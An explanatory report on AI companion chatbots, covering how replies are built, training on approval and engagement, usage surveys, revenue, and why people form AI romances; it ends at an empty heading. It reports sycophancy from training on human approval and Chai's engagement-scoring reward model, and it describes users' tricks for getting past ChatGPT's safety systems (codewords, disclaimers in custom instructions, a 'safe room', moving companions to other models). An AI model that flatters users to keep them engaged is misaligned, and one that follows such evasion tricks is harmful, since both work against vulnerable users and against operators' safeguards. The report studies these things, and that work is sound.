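# AI companions and romantic chatbots: demand, effects on users, and the influence of operators

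## What is an AI companion, and how does it work?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing relationship, whether as a friend, confidant, romantic partner or sexual partner. Nearly all now run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Some companies sell dedicated companion apps, of which Replika and Character.AI are the best known. People also form these relationships with general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

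Some definitions of an AI companion depend on how people use the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention", and its care only has to appear real to the user. Other definitions are narrower. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) covers only chatbots that take the form of customised, partner-like avatars and that companies market for friendship, emotional support or romance. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of the interfaces of five popular apps, also covers only products sold for companionship, though it acknowledges that some people use ChatGPT that way too.

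A narrow definition lets researchers list and count the apps, but it leaves out much of how people use chatbots for companionship. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), general-purpose chatbots are catching up with role-play platforms as a source of companionship, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly share the same underlying software. A broad definition includes general-purpose chatbots but makes it harder to decide who has a companion. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and then complains to it about work may or may not have one. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 3.4% and 39.8% of general-purpose use involves relationship-building, depending on which kinds of conversation are counted.

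Every relationship with an AI companion involves at least a user, an AI system, and an operator, which is the company or person that runs the service and can change how the companion behaves. Other people often help make the companion. On the app Chai, for example, users have created about five million characters, and outside developers submit the language models that generate the characters' replies.

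### What happens to one message

In a hypothetical example, a user named Dev has set up an AI companion called Juno as a dry-witted marine biologist and has chatted with it most nights for two months. One evening he types that his sister has cancelled their Saturday plans again. A few seconds later, Juno replies, "Again? You'd already bought the train ticket. Are you angry, or just tired of it?"

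Before the model receives Dev's sentence, the app's software places other text in front of it. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks system prompts on his weblog, describes them as the hidden prompts that applications use to specify how they should behave. Juno's might require the model to stay in character, keep replies short and end on a question. Only the operator can change the system prompt, and it can do so for every user at once, between one message and the next. Dev would see only the result. Outsiders rarely see system prompts, but in August 2025 the website of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed several. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the one for a conspiracy-theorist character, which includes the instruction "Keep the human engaged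 by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

The persona comes next. According to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a character on Chai consists of a name, a personality description and an example conversation that its creator supplies. Dev wrote Juno's persona, so he can rewrite it. On a platform where people share characters, the ability to rewrite a persona belongs to the character's creator, and the operator can alter or delete any character.

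The software then adds memory by saving facts or summaries, picking out those that seem relevant, and pasting them into the language model's input. Without this, the model would carry nothing over from yesterday's chat, because talking to Dev does not change it. Juno could refer to the train ticket because a stored note mentioned it. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes two such stores: "saved memories", which the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, and "chat history", which the system has gathered from past conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can review, change or remove what ChatGPT has stored. The operator still writes the rules for what the software saves and when it brings an item back.

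Dev's own words come last, after the recent conversation. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the AI characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, write the model's input as a single string:

$$x = [\text{system prompt},\ \text{character instructions},\ \text{conversation history}]$$

An app with memory also adds the notes it retrieves to the text it sends the model. Dev's complaint about Saturday therefore comes at the end of a much longer text, and it is the only part that he alone controls.

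The model now computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one partly at random, adds it to the string and repeats until the reply is complete. The same input can therefore give different replies, and many apps have a button for requesting another. Some operators generate several replies and choose among them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai did this: the chat model drafted several replies (four, in one set of tests), a second model scored each for how engaging it was likely to be, and the user received only the one with the highest score. The operator can change this step by swapping in another model or retraining the old one. RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks the ways of altering a model's character by effect and effort. Prompting takes the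 least effort and is the least stable. Adjusting the model's internal state while it runs comes next, and training, which builds the character into the model itself, has the deepest effect.

Finally, a safety filter, usually a separate program, checks the reply for material that the operator forbids. Many services also check the user's message. In December 2024, Character.AI introduced filters for both users' messages and the chatbot's replies on its teenage accounts. A filter can block a reply or replace it with standard text. The operator sets the filter, though regulators, courts and app stores can press for changes. Juno's line about the train ticket passes the filter. If Dev had written that he wanted to hurt himself, a careful service would have shown him a helpline number, in wording noticeably different from Juno's.

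Dev can edit the companion's persona and perhaps its memory, while the operator can change everything except what Dev types. The operator's power matters more the more attached Dev is.

### Why training can favour warmth and flattery

Companies shape a model's manner largely by training it on human approval. Raters see two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chat model to produce replies that score well. One of Meta's reward models learns by minimising

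$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_c$ the reply that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply outscores the rejected one. Nothing in it records why the rater preferred that reply. If raters lean even slightly towards replies that agree with them, agreement earns points, and training pushes the chat model to collect them. Researchers call the result sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth.

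Training a chatbot on human approval can teach it to flatter in some contexts and with some raters, but how far this happens in practice is unsettled. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews an analysis of data from the AI company Anthropic in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence for this effect mostly observational. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three sets of rater choices and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing was the right thing to do.

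Companion apps have also used time spent as a training signal. Chai's team had 50 million partial conversations to train on, and under its simplest rule a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure. If Juno tells Dev to get some sleep and he does, that reply scores zero. If Juno instead asks one more question and Dev stays until one in the morning, every reply except the last scores one. Irvine and colleagues used reward models of this general kind to choose replies, which lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

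Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' judgement of which reply was more engaging. To help select training examples, it also used predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. In week-long tests on live users, Nie and colleagues found that seven of eight new versions beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% on Meta's measure of engagement breadth and 19.4% on its measure of engagement depth.

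Operators can increase engagement through training. It is reasonable to infer that the gains come from warmth or flattery, since affection and follow-up questions are easy ways to draw another message. Good writing can also hold users. Chai's team found that a model trained on novels kept users better than one trained on ordinary dialogue, which was bland. Knox and colleagues list engagement targets and commercial incentives among the possible causes of harmful traits in companions, but only as hypotheses for others to test.

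### From Boyfriend Maker to Grok

People have credited chatbots with understanding since ELIZA, an imitation psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966 using simple pattern-matching rules. By 2012, phone users could dress a virtual boyfriend and chat with him in Boyfriend Maker, an app from the Japanese studio 36 You. Its chat engine picked up phrases from some users and repeated them to others. This led to reports of references to violent sex and paedophilia, and Apple removed the app, which was rated 4+, that November. A tamer version returned the next spring.

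Replika followed in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. The app gave each user one companion, who could be a "friend" for free or a partner or spouse for a fee. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in September 2022, offered a library of characters that users wrote and shared, many taken from anime and games. The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*.

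On 14 July 2025, xAI added companions to its Grok assistant. Social Media Today lists the first four: Ani, a flirtatious anime character; Valentine, her male counterpart; and Rudy and Bad Rudy, two versions of a panda. Meta had launched user-made characters on its own platforms a year earlier. Both companies now offered companions alongside a general-purpose assistant, which makes the two kinds of product harder to distinguish.

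A popular AI companion service can still go bankrupt. Character.AI barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025, amid lawsuits from families, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer would receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not those of minors. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December, and if the judge approves it, millions of characters will change operator.

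### How operators earn money

Subscriptions are the most visible source of income for AI companion companies. In 2023, Character.AI introduced a $9.99 monthly subscription that offered faster replies and other extras. Qian and colleagues found that subscriptions to many sexual-companion sites unlock explicit content and unlimited messages. Other apps sell in-app currencies, and some also pay the creators of popular characters based on measures such as how many messages the characters attract. A third source of income is advertising, which provides most of Meta's overall revenue.

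Subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising give operators different incentives. A subscription brings in money if the user is still there next month, but within the month a three-hour chat mostly adds to the operator's computing expenses. In-app currency brings in money when a user wants something immediately. Advertising revenue depends directly on how many minutes users spend in the app. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the industry's revenue comes from each source. Qian and colleagues found revenue figures for only 4.2% of the firms that make romantic and sexual companions.

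### Terms for reading the research

Lonely people may seek out companions, so a survey that finds heavy users are lonelier can't show whether the chatbot caused it. A randomised trial can test this by assigning people to conditions by chance. In Chai's randomised trials, some users got the version with the reward model, and the rest got the old version. Those who go without the thing being tested are the control group. With enough people in each group, chance evens out their other differences, so a gap in the results can be attributed to the condition. The result also depends heavily on what the control group does instead, since a companion may look good compared with fifteen minutes of doing nothing but unremarkable compared with a phone call to a friend.

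Chai's 30% gain in retention is relative to the old version. If, hypothetically, 10% of users came back before, 13% would come back now, a rise of three percentage points.

Loneliness has no natural unit, so researchers use questionnaires. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, the standard one, has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for instance, left out, each scored from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. A short version has three questions, and some studies use a single rating from 0 to 100. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

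$$d = \frac{\text{average with the companion} - \text{average in the control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If scores on the 20-question scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and the companion group ends up 2 points less lonely, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 58% of it. All these scales rely on self-reports, and participants in a companion trial usually know whether they had the companion.

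## How many people use AI companions, and how fast is use growing?

In February 2026, about 4% of American adults said they use chatbots for companionship. Surveys of younger people since the spring of 2025 have found that between 72% and nearly 80% have some experience of AI companions. Age explains part of this gap, but differences in the survey questions probably explain more. Results depend on whether researchers ask about ever trying a companion or about using one every week, and on whether they count general-purpose assistants.

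### Surveys of adults

The 4% comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February. Of these adults, 49% used chatbots. Pew asked the chatbot users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and the options included "For companionship" and "For emotional support or advice". Among chatbot users, 8% said yes to companionship and 20% to emotional support or advice, equivalent to 4% and 10% of all adults. Pew also asked half the sample about Character.AI by name, and 3% said they use it.

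These are probably the most trustworthy figures for any country, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling rather than relying on volunteers. However, the cumulative response rate was only 3% after refusals and dropouts. Character.AI was the only dedicated companion app on Pew's list, so the 3% usage figure misses people who use only Replika or Chai. "Ever use" also includes people who open the app only twice a year, while embarrassment could lead some users to say they don't use it.

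Young adults are the most likely to use Character.AI. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 use it, compared with 3% of those aged 30 to 49 and 1% of those 50 and older. The use of chatbots in general for companionship is less concentrated among the young. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 7% of adults under 30, 6% of those aged 30 to 49, 2% of those aged 50 to 64 and 1% of those 65 and older. Far more Americans are aged 30 to 49 than 18 to 29, so most adults who use chatbots for companionship are probably 30 or older.

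Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives 27% as the share of American adult internet users who make significant emotional or social use of AI. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), a Korean news report on the same survey, describes these as people who take personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot. That could include someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to his brother-in-law, who would have no reason to tell Pew that he uses it for companionship. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,000 US adults in May 2026 and selected a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users.

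Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (May 2026) reported a survey of Americans and Britons from research by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience with chatbots for companionship, but under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. The share who felt a bond is much closer to a count of people who have an AI companion, and it is close to what Pew found for adults under 50.

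Surveys from companies with something to sell need more care. Axios (2026) cites a report by the marketing agency VML in which 49% of Gen Z respondents had a "meaningful relationship with AI", a phrase that could include relying on ChatGPT for coursework. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, has published two very different figures. In its Singles in America study, 33% of Gen Z had chatted with an AI as a romantic companion, according to YPulse's *Dating app Match reports nearly half of Gen Z have already used*. In another Match Group survey, of about 1,000 singles aged 18 to 39, 12% of those aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion app in the past three months, mostly out of boredom or for entertainment. Both figures could be right, because the 33% covers any chatbot used at any time, while the 12% covers only dedicated apps used in the past three months.

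### Surveys of teenagers

The most quoted figure about teenagers is that 72% have used AI companions. It comes from Common Sense Media, an American research and advocacy organisation that campaigns on children's use of technology. The organisation surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) described companion use as mainstream teenage behaviour.

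According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the definition that teenagers saw was broad enough that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could qualify. It described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models that power them, though he thought the true number was "likely still a lot of kids".

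The frequency figures are more useful than the 72%. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from the California School Boards Association (CSBA), gives 52% who used companions at least a few times a month, 21% a few times a week and 13% daily. Even the daily figure would mean roughly one teenager in eight, which is a lot. But the same doubt about definitions applies to it, because a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT every evening might have mistakenly counted that as using a companion.

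Common Sense Media's next survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), avoided the word "companion" and asked what children use AI for. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. Some 86% used AI in some form, including the summaries at the top of Google results. Of these users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, but only 8% did so weekly and 5% daily. Among all the children, about 32% had ever done so and 11% did so at least once a week. The share of AI users who had done so was 29% among those aged 9 to 12 and 48% among those aged 16 and 17. Only 5% of all the children would take such problems to a chatbot before anyone else.

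The difference between 72% and 32% doesn't mean that use fell, because discussing a problem with AI is not the same as having an AI friend. But the lower figure makes it hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have had a companion in any strong sense.

In November 2026 Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published the newest large survey results, from online surveys of more than 16,000 young people around the world. About 33% said they had an AI companion, and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes a report by 404 Media. The 33% deserves more weight than most of the high figures because saying you have a companion is a stronger claim than saying you have tried one, although respondents still decided for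 themselves what counted as a companion.

### One country, four totals

A British survey asked both whether people had used a companion and how often, so it can show what the choice of definition does to a national total. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They found that 20.2% had used an AI companion, for which they gave Replika and Character.AI as examples. Of these people, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, 15.6% used one about once a week, 20.8% several times a week and 7.6% daily. The UK has about 55 million adults, so the share for weekly use or more is

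$$0.202 \times (0.156 + 0.208 + 0.076) \approx 0.089$$

or about 4.9 million people.

These totals are almost certainly too high. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up to take surveys, and 92.7% of their sample had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% of the British public in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. The last column makes a crude correction by multiplying each figure by 58/92.7, which assumes that chatbot users on Prolific are no more likely to use companions than chatbot users elsewhere.

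| Who counts as a user | Share of sample | UK adults at face value | UK adults after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever used an AI companion | 20.2% | 11.1 million | 7.0 million |
| Has used one more than once or twice | 13.9% | 7.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Uses one at least weekly | 8.9% | 4.9 million | 3.1 million |
| Uses one daily | 1.5% | 0.8 million | 0.5 million |

So the same survey can be reported as showing about 11 million British users or about half a million daily users. The daily figure is also imprecise because it is based on only about 30 respondents.

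Asking people why they use chatbots gives different totals again. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, and 14% for role-play and character-based chat. That is about 21% and 10% of the whole sample. (The baseline survey for a UK trial of companion-style chatbots found that 33% had used chatbots for companionship or support in the past year.) Men had 51% higher odds than others of using chatbots for role-play but 32% lower odds of using them for personal support, so the definition of companion use also affects whether the typical user appears to be male or female.

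### What companies and analysts count

Operators and app analysts usually count accounts, downloads or visits, all of which far exceed the number of people using a service. *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025), an estimate from the app-analytics company Appfigures, put Character.AI's downloads at 57 million by October 2025. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, gives the service about 181 million visits a month but only around 20 million monthly active users. Download and account totals still include people who deleted the app after ten minutes, and visit totals count the same person every time they return, in this case about nine times a month. The monthly active user figure is the closest to a count of people, though it includes anyone who used the service even once during the month.

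Web traffic has the same problem on a larger scale, because one person can visit a site many times. Qian and colleagues scanned 110 platforms in early 2025 and estimated that they received between 46 and 91 million visits a month from the UK. The top of that range exceeds the country's population. Worldwide, they found about 29 million unique monthly visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites and 13 million to sites that mix several kinds of companionship. Visitors to the mixed sites came about 16 times a month, compared with three times for the romantic and sexual sites, so ranking sites by visits can give a quite different order from ranking them by number of visitors.

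Qian and colleagues also found that 18- to 24-year-olds made up nearly 39% of users of the mixed and romantic sites. They suspect that many users in this group are children who gave a false age. Men made up between 63% and 77% of users in their study, depending on the type of product. Character.AI's traffic is split about equally between men and women, according to Surfshark.

General-purpose assistants have so many users that even if few use them as companions, those few could outnumber the users of dedicated apps. ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to the *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) from Sensor Tower, another app-analytics company. If 2% of them used it as a companion, they would equal Character.AI's entire monthly audience. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the actual percentage.

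Reliable counts for China and Japan are hard to find. Sensor Tower estimates app use from Apple's and Google's stores, which misses most activity in China, where people download apps mainly from domestic stores (*AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, 2026). Qian and colleagues found that about 10% of companion companies had their headquarters in China, even though they searched in English. For South Korea, Kim reports an August 2026 survey of 1,110 Gen Z jobseekers by the recruitment service Jinhaksa Catch. About 70% had confided worries or private feelings to generative AI at least once. When asked whom they turn to first with a problem, 26% chose AI, behind friends (31%) but ahead of family (18%) and romantic partners (13%). However, young jobseekers on a recruitment site are a narrow and possibly anxious group.

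### Do more Americans use companion apps than dating apps?

DatingNews reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, against 330 million on dating and social discovery apps. The gap widened in the figures for 2026, to 705 million hours against 280 million. The claim that more people use companion apps than dating apps seems to confuse hours spent with number of users.

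By number of users, however, dating apps are ahead of AI companions. Boston University's *Plenty of skepticism of AI in dating apps, especially among women* found that 9% of respondents were using a dating app in November 2025 and 37% had used one at some point. An older survey by the Pew Research Center (2023) found that 30% of US adults had ever used a dating site or app, including 53% of those under 30, and that a quarter of under-30s had done so in the past year. By comparison, 3% of adults use Character.AI and 4% use any chatbot for companionship. Companion apps other than Character.AI would need many users to close the gap.

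Both findings can be true if a small group spends a very long time on companion apps. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so 3% is about 8 million people. If they accounted for all 705 million hours, and if that figure covers one quarter, each would spend nearly an hour a day with a companion. The same calculation for 24 million dating-app users gives about eight minutes a day. The true average for companion users is lower than an hour, because teenagers and users of other apps contribute many of the hours, but heavy use by relatively few people is still the most plausible explanation.

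### Revenue and market forecasts

Consumers spend much less on companion apps than the publicity suggests. *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (Gadget Review, 2025) cites Appfigures data showing revenue of $82 million in the first half of 2025, with more than $120 million expected for the year. The top 10% of apps earned 89% of the revenue. Ariel estimates that Character.AI had earned only $11.5 million after store fees since its release, or about 20 cents per download. Its monthly revenue first passed $1 million in August 2025. These estimates cover Apple's and Google's stores, so they omit subscriptions that users buy on the web.

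Including general-purpose assistants makes the total larger and much less certain. Qian and colleagues estimated that companion-like use of assistants was worth between $164 million and $1.8 billion a year, depending on how much of the use they counted. Their percentages imply a total market of between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion. That total includes about 18% of Snapchat's revenue, because roughly that share of its users had talked to its built-in chatbot.

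Forecasts of a market worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars start from these uncertain figures, and compounding widens the gap between them. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies revenue by about 14, which would turn the app-store figure of $120 million into $1.7 billion, but a starting figure of $2.9 billion into $40 billion. Revenue would have to nearly double every year to grow from $120 million to $100 billion in a decade. For comparison, *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* puts worldwide in-app revenue from AI apps of every kind at a little over $5 billion in 2025, and the winning bid for Character.AI was only about $32 million.

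### Which growth claims hold up

Chatbot use in general has clearly grown. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The true rise is probably larger, because the earlier survey asked whether people had *ever used* one, while the later survey asked whether they *ever use* one, which is stricter. Sensor Tower projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Apptopia, another analytics firm, found that use of chatbot apps, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, then fell for three months in a row to August 2026, ending 13.9% below its May peak. School and university holidays may explain some of that drop.

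Companion apps are growing too, though far more slowly than assistants. Appfigures counted 60 million downloads in the first half of 2025, 88% more than a year earlier. The research firm EMARKETER reports that time spent in companion apps grew 40% in the US in 2025, while time in assistant apps grew 411%. Sensor Tower's count of hours for 2026 is about 22% higher than its count for the first quarter of 2025. None of these figures suggests explosive growth, but they measure different things, so they don't prove that growth is slowing.

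DatingNews also says that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and credits this to Sensor Tower. It looks like a mistake. Sensor Tower's own announcement gives that growth rate for all generative AI apps and has no figure for companions. (The same article credits Sensor Tower with Match Group's 12%.)

No one knows how fast the number of people using AI companions is growing. Neither Pew nor Common Sense Media has yet repeated a survey question about companions in the same words, and a rise in hours of use could come from new users or from existing users spending more time.

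## Why do people want romantic and sexual chatbots, and who supplies them?

Most visitors to dedicated companion sites go to the romantic and sexual ones, but those sites probably get less than a third of the visits. By Qian and colleagues' counts, and ignoring people who use both, romantic and sexual sites have 69% of the visitors. But visitors to the sites that mix several kinds of companionship return far more often. Multiplying monthly visitors, in millions, by visits per person gives the romantic and sexual sites a share of only

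$$\frac{29 \times 3}{(29 \times 3) + (13 \times 16)} \approx 0.29$$

The share of companion use that is romantic or sexual must be higher than 29%, since people also use the mixed sites for romance.

Estimates of how often people use general-purpose assistants for romantic or sexual role-play vary too widely to be very useful. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. Those conversations came from people who let researchers record them in return for free, anonymous access, which was likely to appeal to people who did not want sexual chats linked to their own accounts. Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude conversations put romantic or sexual role-play below 0.1%, but Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it. The true figure for assistants in general is probably much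 closer to Anthropic's, though even 0.1% of ChatGPT's billion monthly mobile users would be a million people.

Surveys can also mislead. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a counselling firm's survey of 1,012 US adults, in which 28% reported an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. That is very hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship of any kind. "Intimate" could include telling ChatGPT about a divorce, and the firm benefits from alarming numbers because it sells counselling.

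### The "My Boyfriend is AI" community

Reddit's main forum for people with AI partners, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, had just over 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it. They collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each post on 19 points, such as how the relationship began and what harms the poster described.

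The labels are rough. The team gave the same task to a second model, GPT-5-nano, and compared the results. Where a post could receive several labels, they divided the number of labels that both models chose by the number that either chose:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two models' sets of labels for one post. The average was 0.506, so the models agreed on only about half the labels. The percentages below are also shares of posts rather than members, so a member who posts often counts more than once.

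In 10.2% of the posts Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, the relationship began by accident, most often while the person was using a chatbot for work or some other task. In 6.5%, the person was looking for a companion. The remaining 83% didn't mention how it started. About four in ten of the posts that gave an origin therefore described a deliberate search, so the paper's conclusion that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" is too strong. Members may also prefer to say the relationship began by accident because this counters the stereotype of the desperate loner. One member "only made a ChatGPT account to see what all the fuss was about", then started adding emoji and endearments, and eventually called the chatbot Edgar Bloom.

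ChatGPT was the most common companion platform, named in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika's users have their own forum, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT leads the whole market for AI romance.

Some members closely follow the customs of human courtship. One announced an engagement after five months, with a ring that the companion had picked from photos. Another proposed on one knee, but the companion refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The member kept courting her until she relented.

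| What the post described | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support available at any time | 11.9% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding human relationships | 4.3% |
| Damage to relationships with family or friends | 2.1% |
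| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

The model classified 25.4% of posts as showing a clear net benefit to the person's life and 3.0% as showing a clear net harm. This eight-to-one ratio is weak evidence about AI partners in general, because the forum exists to support these relationships, its members vote posts up or down, and people who quit unhappily have little reason to stay and write about it. The paper's overview also describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes every post that didn't mention a human partner.

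### How ChatGPT users get round its restrictions

*Large Language Lovers* covers far fewer people, but its interviews allowed follow-up questions. Between October and December 2025 its researchers interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the same forum, which by then had more than 75,000 members. Eleven of the interviewees were women, and seven were aged 35 to 44. The relationships had lasted about ten months on average. None of the 13 had set out to find a romantic partner, which supports the Reddit posts' accounts of relationships that began by accident. At least five had a human partner, and only one had kept the companion secret from a spouse.

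Many used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not designed for romance. They found it stricter after GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and they responded with workarounds. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off the safety systems. Two stated in their custom instructions, which ChatGPT receives with each conversation, that they knew the relationship was a simulation. Another asked the companion to return to an imagined safe room where they could talk freely. Most also had "anchor words", phrases from their history with the companion that tended to bring back the familiar persona.

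When none of this worked, some users copied their instructions and records of past conversations into Claude, Grok, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Moving a companion is possible because so much of it is text, though a different model responds to that text differently. One interviewee said her companion on Grok said the same things as before but was "maybe a little less poetic". She refused to use jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, because that felt like hacking her companion.

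The interviewees mostly resented the restrictions, which three of them thought existed to protect companies from liability. A few survey respondents preferred the newer model, including one whose companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". *Large Language Lovers* reports that the disruptions rarely ended relationships. However, the researchers recruited mainly through companion communities, so they probably missed people who gave up when ChatGPT refused.

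### What users say they want

The Reddit users talked mainly about being loved and understood. Romance was the most common need, appearing in 23.3% of the posts, followed by entertainment (15.1%). Sex appeared in only 3.2%, though people may be shy about discussing it on a public forum, and visitors to an erotic site would surely answer differently.

Users often mention that the companion is always there and doesn't judge them. Five of the 13 interviewees valued the lack of judgement. One Reddit member with borderline personality disorder wrote that her brain searches every conversation with a human for signs of hatred. With her companion, Solin, she said it is "completely still", which left her with more energy for her human friends.

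Other people want protection from being hurt. One still sees friends but considers dating not "worth the risk". Another wrote that her companion would never abuse her, cheat on her, take her money or give her a disease. For people who have had bad experiences, this is a considered preference. Six of the interviewees described past trauma, including bereavement, but grief was the reason for starting in only 0.3% of the Reddit posts, or about five.

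Some people also want companions for fantasy. One interviewee's relationship began as role-play with a television character. A Reddit member said she explored things with her companion that she had never dared to explore with her husband, who welcomed it. Such fantasy seldom requires users to believe the companion is human, and only 1.3% of posts treated it as fully human.

Eight of the 13 interviewees volunteered that they had ADHD or autism, and many said it was a key reason why the relationship suited them. Some had used the companion to recognise or understand their condition. Users can ask a chatbot what it meant, or send it several messages about the same subject, without getting an impatient reply.

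Only 0.1% of the forum posts, from one or two people, gave practice for human relationships as the purpose of using an AI companion, although this is a common argument for them. More posts (3.1%) reported that human relationships had improved as a side effect, while 2.0% reported that these relationships had suffered. One interviewee said the companion had helped her "to be more social with humans".

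### Women and men

Men and women may favor different products. Men are a clear majority in Qian and colleagues' web-traffic figures, and they seem to dominate the dedicated sites, many of which sell explicit content. The ChatGPT interviews suggest a mostly female market, possibly because women more often begin with an assistant and let a relationship develop out of ordinary conversation. That would fit the British survey, in which role-play users skewed male but people seeking personal support did not.

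The evidence for the second half is thin. Reddit users are pseudonymous, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues couldn't count how many were women, and women may be more willing to volunteer for interviews. A sister forum, r/MyGirlfriendIsAI, had only one post when the researchers looked. Few men may have AI girlfriends on ChatGPT, or they could be discussing them elsewhere or not at all.

### Who supplies them

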